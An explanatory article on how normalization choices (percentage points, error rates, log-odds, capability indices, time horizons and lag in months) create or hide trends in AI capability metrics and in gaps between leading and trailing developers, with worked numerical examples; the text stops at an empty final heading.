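# How normalization choices create or hide trends in AI capability and safety metrics

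## What it means to normalize an AI metric

Normalizing a metric means expressing a raw result relative to something else, such as money spent, human performance or number of uses, so that results from different systems or dates can be compared. Claims that artificial intelligence is improving faster, slowing down or becoming safer all rely on normalization, because they compare models that differ in cost, age and purpose. The choice of normalization can change which of these claims the same measurements seem to support.

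Suppose a developer releases three models a year apart. On the same test they answer 90%, 95% and 97.5% of the questions correctly, and one attempt at a question costs $1, $4 and $16.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 90% | 95% | 97.5% |
| Gain in percentage points | | 5 | 2.5 |
| Error rate | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Log-odds | 2.20 | 2.94 | 3.66 |
| Cost per attempt | $1 | $4 | $16 |
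| Cost per correct answer | $1.11 | $4.21 | $16.41 |

The score suggests a slowdown because the second gain is half the first, while the error rate suggests steady progress because each model makes half as many mistakes as the one before. The log-odds (the natural logarithm of successes divided by failures, explained below) rise by 0.75 and then 0.72, which is also nearly steady. A buyer reading the bottom row will conclude that a correct answer has become almost four times as expensive with each release.

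The bottom row uses the formula that *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) gives for single problems, which divides the expected cost of one attempt by the probability that it succeeds. If a model succeeds 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, a user needs 1/0.9 = 1.11 attempts on average to get a correct answer, which cost $1.11 at $1 each. Two independent attempts with model A cost $2 and include at least one right answer 99% of the time. If the user can tell right answers from wrong ones, that beats model C at an eighth of the price. But a score of 90% could also come from a model that always solves nine questions in ten and never solves the tenth. Retrying is then useless, and the formula gives an infinite cost for the tenth question.

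### What goes into a raw score

Most raw results in this field come from benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a benchmark dataset as a curated set of questions and answers for measuring a language model's performance. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark in more detail, as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is exact match, so an answer scores only if it matches the reference answer. Safety benchmarks have the same parts, but the phenomenon tends to be harder to define. Bean and colleagues observe that alignment benchmarks often target phenomena with contested definitions, such as "harmlessness".

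Even a raw score involves interpretation, because someone has to choose its scale and denominator. A score of 90% is the result of counting the exact matches, dividing them by the number of questions on a particular list, giving every question the same weight, and setting the ends of the scale at none right and all right.

The choice of questions alone can change the trend. Suppose the imaginary test has 200 questions, so that the three models get 180, 190 and 195 right, and that 100 of the questions are so easy that all three models solve them. If the test's designers had left those out, the same models would score 80%, 90% and 95%. The gains would be 10 points and then 5, twice as large as before, though the error rate would still halve each time, from 20% to 10% to 5%. The designers normalize the raw score when they choose the questions, so going back to it doesn't avoid normalization.

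### Five choices behind a trend line

Anyone who draws a trend line makes five choices, whether or not they notice making them:

- what to count, such as correct answers, finished tasks, harmful replies or accidents;
- what to divide by, which is the denominator: questions, attempts, users, dollars, units of computing;
- what to compare the result with, which is the baseline: a group of people, an earlier model, an earlier trend;
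- what scale to plot it on;
- what period to cover, and which models to include.

A specification is one complete set of these choices. Published charts rarely include their full specification, and the companies whose models are on the chart often choose what to count. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, point out that peer-reviewed papers are no longer the main place where developers establish what their models can do. Developers now mostly do this in announcements on company blogs and in the press, where they pick which benchmark results to show.

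*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, is unusually explicit about its specification, so readers can see all five choices.

Epoch AI used four metrics. The first was its own capability index, a single score that a statistical model estimates from many benchmarks while also estimating how hard each benchmark is. The second was the time horizon published by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. The other two were an index of mathematics results and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

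For WeirdML V2, the analysts also subtracted the score that guessing would earn and divided by the difference between the highest attainable score and the guessing score. If guessing earns 25% and the ceiling is 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes (60 − 25)/(95 − 25), or 50%. They put time horizons on a logarithmic scale. They fitted a single straight line to the data from 2023 onward as a baseline, then checked whether other curves predicted later results better. They selected models in several ways, for example by taking only those that set a new record, or only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

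Three of the metrics accelerated and WeirdML V2 did not. How the analysts selected models made little difference, so the result depended mostly on which metric they used. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent training at anything like WeirdML's restrictive conditions. It also acknowledges that the benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering), too few to detect a break with much confidence. The three accelerating metrics rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and where developers have concentrated their effort. The evidence for acceleration in those areas is good, but it doesn't readily extend to AI in general.

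Metrics that show the same direction of change can differ in its size and timing. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, while METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster in October of that year.

### Points, ratios and logarithms

A score that rises from 90% to 95% has gained five percentage points, which is a 5.6% increase in the score (5 divided by 90) and a 50% cut in errors. All three figures are correct, so the writer of a press release can choose the most favorable one. Absolute and relative changes differ more when the starting figure is small, as it usually is in safety work. If a model's rate of harmful replies falls from 2% to 1%, it has fallen by one percentage point, or 50%.

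Axes raise the same issue in visual form. On a linear axis, equal distances stand for equal differences, so the step from 1 to 2 is as long as the step from 9 to 10. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, and the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. The distinction matters most for exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every period of the same length. If it starts at y₀ and doubles every T days, then after t days it has reached

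y = y₀ × 2^(t/T).

This curve gets steeper and steeper on a linear axis but is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where a shorter doubling time T gives a steeper line. The same data can therefore look explosive on one chart and calm on another.

A doubling time of T days corresponds to a yearly growth factor of 2^(365/T). METR used to estimate that time horizons doubled every seven months (about 213 days), or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, put the newer pace at about tenfold a year, which corresponds to a doubling time of about 110 days, or 3.6 months.

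That change of pace can be described in several ways, and choosing among them is also a normalization. The doubling time fell by roughly half, from 7 months to 3.6. The yearly growth factor tripled, from 3.3 to 10. Over two years, the old pace multiplies the horizon by about 11 and the new one by about 100, a ninefold difference. Doublings per year (1.7 before, 3.3 after) is probably the least misleading unit for comparing two exponential rates, because the ratio between two such rates, unlike the ratio between two growth factors, does not depend on how long a period the writer picks.

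Percentages need different treatment because they have a ceiling, so a score of 97.5% cannot double. Log-odds, which have no upper limit, replace the score with the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. For a success rate p, this is ln(p/(1−p)). Scores of 90%, 95% and 97.5% correspond to 9, 19 and 39 successes per failure, and the logarithms of these ratios are the 2.20, 2.94 and 3.66 in the table. A score of 50% gives zero, and 10% gives −2.20. Near the top of the range, halving the error rate adds a little over 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, which is why the log-odds of the three models rise so evenly.

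Converting scores to log-odds stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 to the log-odds, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75, so the same five-point gain counts nearly four times as much. Whether it should depends on how the score will be used.

### Correct numbers and relevant numbers

Arguments about AI trends often confuse whether somebody computed a number correctly with whether it is the right number for the question at hand. Researchers have recently done good work on both questions for METR's time horizon.

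METR's original analysis estimates how long a task takes people by averaging the successful human attempts, and treats that average as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty included, and also tried accounting for failed human attempts. Counting the failures raised models' time horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The likely reason, given the algebra above, is that an error multiplying every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole line up or down on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler notes that such an error could arise if METR's harder tasks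 went to stronger people, which the available data could not test.

The doubling time looks fairly solid as a calculation, but each doubling is not necessarily an equal amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty for an AI rises with the time a task takes a person. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on the chart. Readers can use the horizon as it stands to see how long a task AI can handle, but they need a correction like Fithian's to judge whether underlying ability has improved steadily.

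A single accuracy figure can be used to estimate two different things. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the test's fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The two estimates may be close, but generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the test's questions are only a sample of that population. As a result, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. In the opening example, Models B and C are five answers apart on a 200-question test. That gap shows which model did better on those 200 questions, but it is much weaker evidence of which would do better on another 200 like them.

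Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks suggests that benchmark designers often neglect both questions. Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it claims to measure.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that careful design alone doesn't solve the problem for trends. A higher score is usually good evidence that one model is better than another, even if the test is only loosely linked to the ability. Claims about the speed of progress need a closer link, because they compare the sizes of improvements. Saying that progress has slowed means that the latest improvement was smaller than the one before. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but hardly anyone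 would say 50% better. There is also no general rule for converting points into ability. Lewis suggests that for an autopilot, the last fraction of a percent may be all that counts, while for scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero could be transformative.

Lewis concludes that AI capability has no good vertical axis. That seems right for capability in general, where nobody can say what one unit would be, but less so for narrower questions that have their own units. A company that pays $50 to repair each wrong answer can add the average repair cost to the cost of an attempt and get $6.00 per question for model A, $6.50 for model B and $17.25 for model C. At $1,000 per wrong answer, the figures are $101, $54 and $41, and the order reverses. The company has to know what a mistake costs before it can say whether the models have improved for its purposes. NIST's *Towards Best Practices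 for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes a draft guide to benchmark testing that likewise starts with defining the evaluation's objective and selecting benchmarks, before running any tests.

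## Choosing between percentage points, error rates, log-odds and an index

Scales differ in which comparisons they support. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race, where the runner-up may be a second or a minute behind the winner. On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same rise as from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, because zero is only the freezing point of water. A ratio scale, such as money, time or counts, also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense.

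A benchmark score is on a ratio scale when it is read as a count of correct answers, since 60 right answers are twice as many as 30. But it is usually only an ordinal measure of the ability behind those answers, meaning that it ranks two models, but the size of the gap depends on how many questions the designers happened to include at difficulties between the models' levels. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the choice facing a designer with room for 1,000 questions. If the questions are all about equally hard, the benchmark is very sensitive to small improvements near that difficulty but barely detects improvements elsewhere. If their difficulty varies widely, the benchmark covers a wide range of ability, but its results are noisier because there are few questions at each level. A steadily improving model will therefore go from low to high scores much faster on the first benchmark than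 on the second.

Claims about acceleration therefore need at least an interval scale.

### How rescaling changes the shape of a trend

Suppose x is performance on one scale at time t, and y = g(x) is the same performance on another scale that keeps the order, so that g always increases. By the chain rule, y rises at the rate

y′ = g′(x)·x′.

Because g′ is positive, whatever improves on one scale improves on the other. Differentiating again gives the acceleration:

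y″ = g″(x)·(x′)² + g′(x)·x″.

The term g′(x)·x″ carries over any acceleration already in x. The term g″(x)·(x′)² comes from the curvature of g, and it is present even when x rises at a constant speed. If g curves upward strongly enough, a slowdown in x becomes an acceleration in y. The curvature term vanishes only when g is a straight line, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A claim such as "progress became 90% faster" then comes out the same on both scales.

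If we know only the order of performance levels, rescaling can turn any rising curve into any other rising curve. An analyst can do this by relabeling each level with the desired curve's value on the date when models reached that level.

Log-odds and percentages are a tame example. In the table, a model's log-odds rise by exactly 1 a year.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
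| Log-odds | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Score | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| Gain in percentage points | | 7 | 15 | 23 | 23 | 15 | 7 |
| Cut in error rate | | 8% | 17% | 32% | 46% | 56% | 60% |

The score seems to surge and then stall in the last three years. Measured by the share of remaining errors removed each year, progress keeps speeding up, even in those three years. The only change in year 3 was that the score passed 50%, where the curve that converts log-odds into percentages stops bending upward and starts bending downward.

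Percentage points can also hide a real slowdown. If log-odds start at −4 and rise by 1.5, then 1.2, then 1.0, the scores are 2%, 8%, 21% and 43%, and each gain in percentage points is larger than the last.

The error rate is 100% minus the score, so its chart is the same curve upside down. Switching from scores to error rates changes the apparent trend only when the writer compares error rates as ratios ("half as many mistakes") or plots them on a logarithmic axis.

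### Emergent abilities

The best-known dispute about this kind of rescaling concerns "emergent abilities". In 2022 Wei and colleagues described abilities that larger language models had but small ones lacked, and that could not have been predicted by extending the trend from the small models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and specialized coding tasks as examples, and still presents the matter as contested.

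*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the suddenness came from the scoring. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit sum right with independent probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 50% to 90% in steps of 10 percentage points, the exact-match score, which counts only fully correct answers, goes 3%, 8%, 17%, 33%, 59%. With a 20-digit answer, the score stays below 0.1% until p passes 70%, then reaches 12% at 90%. Because g(p) = p⁵ curves upward everywhere, steady progress on digits must look like acceleration on whole answers. Quanta Magazine reports that when the three researchers gave credit for individual digits instead, the models' addition improved gradually with size.

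Short tests make the effect stronger. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% will score zero on a 100-question test nine times out of ten, so slow improvement will look like a flat line at zero on the chart. Schaeffer and colleagues found that some claimed jumps also disappeared with better statistics.

Later work is consistent with this arithmetic, but it doesn't support the conclusion that every jump is an illusion. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and plotted their results against training loss (how badly a model predicts the next piece of text) rather than size. On MMLU, an exam with four options per question, accuracy stayed near the 25% expected from guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed gradually rather than suddenly. The probability that the models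 assigned to the correct option, a continuous measure, turned upward at the same point. This is good evidence that right-or-wrong marking didn't create the upturn. However, another continuous measure of prediction error, the Brier score, was already improving before that point. Du and colleagues reply that a better Brier score doesn't always mean better performance on the task.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared training runs with different random seeds. On a test of adding longer numbers, the runs fell into clusters even under a continuous error measure, so scoring thresholds can't fully explain the jumps. A jump between one model size and the next may therefore partly reflect chance variation between runs. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects to the statistic Schaeffer and colleagues used to identify jumps. Four models scoring 5%,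 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of 8.5 (the full range of 85 points divided by the median step of 10), which is below the cutoff, although most people would call the last step a jump.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a sensible standard: a claim of emergence is stronger when it holds across different metrics, prompts and subsets of questions, and when someone can find a mechanism behind it. But a surge that depends on the metric may still matter. Someone who needs correct sums can't use an answer with four of its five digits right, so for them the model did become useful quite suddenly. Per-digit accuracy is better for anticipating that change.

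### The same problem in school tests

This problem also arises in education research. Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, used two large surveys to test whether the gap in reading scores between Black and white American pupils grows from the start of kindergarten to third grade. They rescaled the scores in ways that kept the children in the same order. Plausible rescalings reversed the growth of the gap in one survey and greatly reduced it in the other.

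If one pupil's test score rises from 10% to 50% and another's rises from 20% to 65%, the gap between them grows from 10 to 15 percentage points but shrinks from 0.81 to 0.62 in log-odds.

Bond and Lang's follow-up, *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test Score Gap in Grades K-7*, notes that if test scores only rank children, they are consistent with almost any trend in the gap, including one in which it starts small and declines. Bond and Lang therefore replaced each score with the average amount of education that children with that score eventually completed, which has a natural unit. On this scale, the gap appeared to grow rapidly in the early school years, but after they corrected for measurement error, it was large and roughly constant. An outside quantity can therefore supply the units that a test lacks, but the trend then depends on the quantity chosen. Using adult earnings instead of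 education, for example, could produce a different trend.

### Guessing and faulty questions

The accuracy of a log-odds or error-rate comparison depends on the floor and ceiling it assumes. On a four-option test, a model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest will score k + (1 − k)/4. Solving for k gives the correction for guessing that Epoch AI applied to WeirdML, with a ceiling of 100% in this example.

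This correction is a straight-line rescaling, so it can't change the shape of a single benchmark's trend in percentage points, but it does change ratios and log-odds. When a model's raw score on a four-option test rises by a third, from 30% to 40%, its corrected score, which estimates the share of answers the model knows, triples from 6.7% to 20%. The correction also raises the gain in log-odds from 0.44 to 1.25. It assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random, which is too crude for a model that can rule out two options. A model that scores below the guessing rate gets a negative corrected score, for which log-odds are undefined.

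The ceiling matters just as much near the top. Suppose 2% of the questions have wrong answers in the key, so a perfect model would score 98%. The step from 95% to 97.5%, which halved the error rate in the opening example, now cuts avoidable errors from 3% to 0.5%, a factor of six. The gain in log-odds, with 98% as the ceiling, is 1.82 instead of 0.72. A few bad questions can therefore create or hide an acceleration on a nearly solved benchmark.

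### From log-odds to a capability index

No single benchmark covers a long period, because early models all score near zero on hard tests and later models all score near 100% on easy ones. Item response theory is a way around this. Psychometricians developed it so that they could compare students who had sat different exams. Its usual formula for the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

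Here θ is the ability of the person or model, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is its slope, which determines how quickly success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. The log-odds of success equal a(θ − b), so log-odds on one test are an ability scale for that test, up to a shift and a stretch.

Suppose model P scores 88% on an old benchmark with difficulty 0 and slope 1. Its log-odds are 2, so its ability is 2. P scores 12% on a new benchmark, and model Q, which was not tested on the old one, scores 50%. If the new benchmark also has a slope of 1, P's score implies that the benchmark's difficulty must be 4, so Q's ability is 4. If the slope is 2, the difficulty is only 3, and the improvement from P to Q is half as large. Results from a second model tested on both benchmarks would help determine the slope. In practice, the method needs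 many overlapping results.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It estimated the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced all the scores together. It used each benchmark's average score rather than results on individual questions, which many benchmarks don't publish. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence.

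The scores can't determine the zero or the unit of such a scale. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set both the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande, an older test of commonsense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the regularly updated version, and it covers 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the analysts now fit the formula with Bayesian statistics, which give each model a range of plausible values. They include a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, since scores near 0% or 100% carry little information. They then rescale the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These two scores have no margin of error because all the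 other models are measured against them. A score of 150 is therefore not 15% better than 130, just as 23 degrees Celsius is not 15% hotter than 20. The analysts refit everything together when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it.

Slopes differ a lot between benchmarks. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same estimated difficulty, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. The same improvement in a model, from 140 to 150 on the index, should therefore raise its score by 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI.

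### Evidence for the index, and its false alarms

A single-number index is plausible only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found that they do, with an average rank correlation of 0.73 across 15 benchmarks with enough shared models. The median correlation between a benchmark and the index was 0.90, but this is partly circular because the index is built from those benchmarks.

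Ho and colleagues checked their index against an outside measure, METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line between the index and the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both and keeping the rest for validation. The index accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. The estimated rate of progress was also fairly insensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Across 100 random selections, the median rate was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64.

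Detecting a change in the rate of progress is harder. Ho and colleagues created artificial data with a known trend, then looked for a break after which the index rose faster. When the rate of progress doubled for all models under moderate noise, the method detected the change within two to three months. But in data with no acceleration, it still falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the period.

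An observer who puts the probability of a real acceleration at 50%, and assumes that the method never misses one, should raise that estimate only to 72% after an alarm (1 divided by 1.38). An observer who starts at 20% should raise it to about 40%. On the real data, the method found a break in April 2024, after which the index rose 1.95 times as fast, just short of the twofold threshold for an alarm. That result alone justifies little more than looking at other evidence.

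### Does capability have units?

Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls the index linear and suggests that in theory a rise of 10 points should be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. Skeptics who think AI capability has no good vertical axis reply that the linearity comes from the formula. On a benchmark with slope 1, a step from 50% to 60% is worth 0.41 units on the logistic curve, and a step from 80% to 90% is worth 0.81. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, on which the two steps are worth the same. It fitted the data just as well (an R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the logistic curve), so the scores alone can't show which spacing is right.

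The skeptics also worry about changes in the set of benchmarks. In the example of P and Q, a steeper slope on the new test halved the measured progress. The statistical model estimates each benchmark's slope from the same scores it uses to rate the AI models, and it can separate slopes from ratings only by assuming that every benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape. Designers build new tests to tell the current leading models apart, and many recent tests concentrate on mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning, which developers also train for. An index that adds these tests may give more weight to the strengths of the newest models and show an acceleration that a fixed set of tests would not.

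Even an index without these faults would measure only a model's tendency to answer benchmark questions correctly. Converting that tendency into mathematical ability or economic value requires another function, g, whose shape nobody knows.

An index that predicts results not used to build it carries real information in a single number, but those predictions don't establish its units. An analyst could transform the index in any way that preserves order, adjust the curves that convert it to scores, and predict exactly the same scores.

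A straight-line relationship with some outside quantity is better evidence. The index has one with the logarithm of the time horizon, and Ho and colleagues report that it also appears to rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. If that holds, each equal step on the index requires multiplying compute by the same factor, which makes the unit meaningful to anyone planning a training budget. The support is thin so far, since their estimates come from three families of Llama models with four models each. A linear relationship also doesn't settle which scale measures capability itself. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so the same evidence fits describing the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 as 20 points or as a roughly sixteenfold increase in time horizon.

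The skeptics seem right that nothing in the data guarantees that one point of ECI represents the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. Their argument is strongest against small changes of slope and comparisons between distant parts of the scale. It is weaker against large differences, or against a change of pace that appears under several curves and several sets of benchmarks.

### Matching the scale to the question

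Percentage points are suitable when every success is worth the same. A help desk that gets 10,000 requests a month resolves 500 more when its success rate rises by five points, whether the rate started at 50% or 90%.

When mistakes cost money or do harm, the ratio of error rates is more informative, provided the writer also gives the rates themselves. Halving a 10% error rate prevents 500 failures a month at that help desk, while halving a 0.1% rate prevents five.

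Log-odds are useful for following one benchmark from low scores to high ones, once the analyst has corrected for guessing and faulty questions. They become erratic when scores are very close to 0% or 100%. On a 200-question test, going from 198 right answers to 199 adds 0.70 to the log-odds, about as much as going from 100 to 133, and a perfect score has infinite log-odds.

An index is the best choice when the models took different tests, or when the period is too long for any one benchmark to cover. It suits questions about ranking, large differences and relative pace. It is a poor guide to whether a model can do a particular job, and the relevant benchmark or a direct trial is better for that.

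If none of these units fits the question, comparing dates is safer. The date when one model first matches another's score is the same on every scale that preserves the order of scores, even though the size of the gap between the models depends on the scale.

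## Measuring the gap between leading and trailing models

Claims that one group of developers is catching up with another are about the distance between two trends. They usually compare open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) with closed ones, China with the United States, or small budgets with large ones. People who agree on every test result can still disagree about whether the gap is closing.

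Suppose two developers each improve by one log-odds unit a year, and the leader stays exactly one unit ahead.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's score | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95.3% | 98.2% |
| Trailing score | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95.3% |
| Gap in percentage points | 23 | 23 | 15 | 7 | 3 |
| Gap in log-odds | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ratio of error rates | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
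| Lag in months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The trailing developer has almost caught up in percentage points, but the gap in log-odds hasn't changed. A customer who pays for mistakes will think the gap has widened, because the trailing model used to make 1.5 times as many errors as the leader and now makes 2.6 times as many.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage of the leader's score, which in this example falls from 46% to 3%. Rogelberg's *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (2026) reported on Stanford University's AI Index. The index put the American lead at 2.7% in March, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). China Daily also cites Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of the gap, which fell from 15% early in the year to 9% in May and about 3% after a DeepSeek release in September. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to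 a record-low 6%* gives the figure for June.

Some of that fall could come from scores approaching 100%, and the leader's score shows how much. If the leader scored 80% in May and the best Chinese model scored 9% lower, at 73%, they were 0.4 log-odds units apart. The same 0.4 units would look like a 3% gap only if the leader reached about 94%. If the leader was still below that in autumn, Chinese models really did gain ground on that test. Readers can't check this when only the percentage gap is published.

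### Why bounded measures show convergence

In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) work out which measures must show convergence in the long run. They compare two hypothetical developers that share the same improvements in hardware and methods. One spends a constant amount on training, while the other, at the frontier, multiplies its spending every year. Using published estimates, they assume that each year hardware becomes 1.36 times as efficient, methods become 2.8 times as efficient, and frontier spending triples. The small developer's effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) then grows about 3.8-fold a year, and the frontier developer's grows about 11.4-fold.

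Let P(C) be performance at effective compute C, on any measure that changes smoothly and never falls as compute rises. Fogelson and colleagues call the measure "meek" if, for all yearly growth factors b > a > 1 and any starting level C₀,

P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as t → ∞.

The name comes from an earlier paper on whether "meek models" will inherit the earth. Every other measure of this kind is "mighty", and on those the gap never closes for good, though it may settle at a constant size instead of growing.

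Any measure with an upper bound is meek, meaning that the gap between the leading and trailing developers eventually vanishes. Both developers' compute grows without limit, so their scores approach the same ceiling. A test scored from 0 to 100% will therefore eventually show convergence, no matter how much faster the leader's compute grows.

Unbounded measures can also be meek, but only if they grow extremely slowly. Provided the measure's slope against log log C eventually only rises or only falls, it is meek exactly when

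P(C) / log log C → 0 as C → ∞.

The double logarithm comes from the exponential growth of compute. The logarithms of the two developers' compute, t·log b + log C₀ and t·log a + log C₀, keep moving apart, but their ratio approaches log b / log a. Taking logarithms again turns a fixed ratio into a fixed difference, so a measure that grew like log log C would show a permanent gap of log(log b / log a), or 0.6 with the growth rates above. Few useful measures grow that slowly. Raising compute a hundredfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations, adds only 0.08 to log log C.

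Many meek measures have mighty counterparts. Accuracy is meek, but the "number of nines" of reliability (99%, 99.9% and so on) is mighty because it has no upper limit and rises roughly in line with log C. The time horizon is also mighty. If a task consists of n independent steps and a model fails each with probability ε, it finishes the task half the time when n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − ε), or about 0.69/ε. By this measure, two models that fail 2% and 1% of steps can manage tasks of 34 and 69 steps. If their failure rates fall to 0.2% and 0.1%, they can manage 346 and 693 steps. The gap in per-step success rates has then shrunk from 1 percentage point to 0.1, while the gap in task length has grown from 35 steps to 347.

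Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this by plotting one trend on both scales. They take METR's older estimate that time horizons double every seven months, start both developers at GPT-4's level in March 2023, and assume the small developer follows the same path at 55% of the speed. Calculating from their constants gives a gap in time horizon of about 10 hours in early 2027 and 1,300 hours four years later. The gap in success on one-hour tasks peaks at about 34 percentage points in late 2026, then falls to 7 by early 2031 and below 1 by 2035. The gap on four-hour tasks peaks more than a year later, at 47 points. Fogelson and colleagues describe the curves as stylized estimates, and the leaders' horizons have lately been doubling much faster than every seven months.

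The figure also shows the theorems' main limitation, which is that they describe the long run. On a meek measure, the gap between two developers who start level must widen before it closes, and a decade of widening is consistent with the mathematics. The argument also assumes that both developers follow the same curve. If the leaders keep their best methods secret, the others will climb more slowly, though Fogelson and colleagues reply that any lasting rate of shared progress is enough for eventual convergence. That is true in the limit but not much help to someone planning for 2028. The theorems are most useful as a warning that a shrinking gap on a percentage score is weak evidence of a shrinking gap on any other measure.

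### Lag in months

The main alternative is to measure how long a trailing model takes to match an earlier leader. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the simplest version, which counts the time from the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high to the trailing model's release date. By that rule, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 3.4 months behind in June 2026. It scored 51 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, matching GPT-5.4.

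A lag compares dates, so it doesn't depend on the scale. If the leader improves steadily, the lag equals the gap divided by the leader's pace. In the opening example, a gap of one log-odds unit at a pace of one unit a year gives a lag of 12 months. If both developers doubled their pace, the lag would drop to six months even though the gap stayed at one unit.

A developer's measured lag depends on when it is calculated. Between releases, the lag grows by a day every day, and it drops when the next model comes out. If a developer releases a model every six months, and each matches where a steadily improving leader stood four months before, the developer's lag is 4 months on release days, nearly 10 just before the next release, and 7 on average. Estimates made at release, like yaroslavvb's, measure the lag at its lowest.

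Epoch AI averages over days instead. It found that from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models were four months behind the leaders on its capability index. That estimate counts a model as having caught up unless the older leader was significantly better. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months. The average gap on the index was 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Converting points into time using those two models' release dates gives a lag of about eight and a half months.

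Epoch AI's earlier estimate, from October 2025, was a gap of three months and 7 points. The difference between the two estimates is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the earlier one averages over almost three years and the later one over only five months. The later estimate of 8 points also has a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

### Estimates for open and Chinese models

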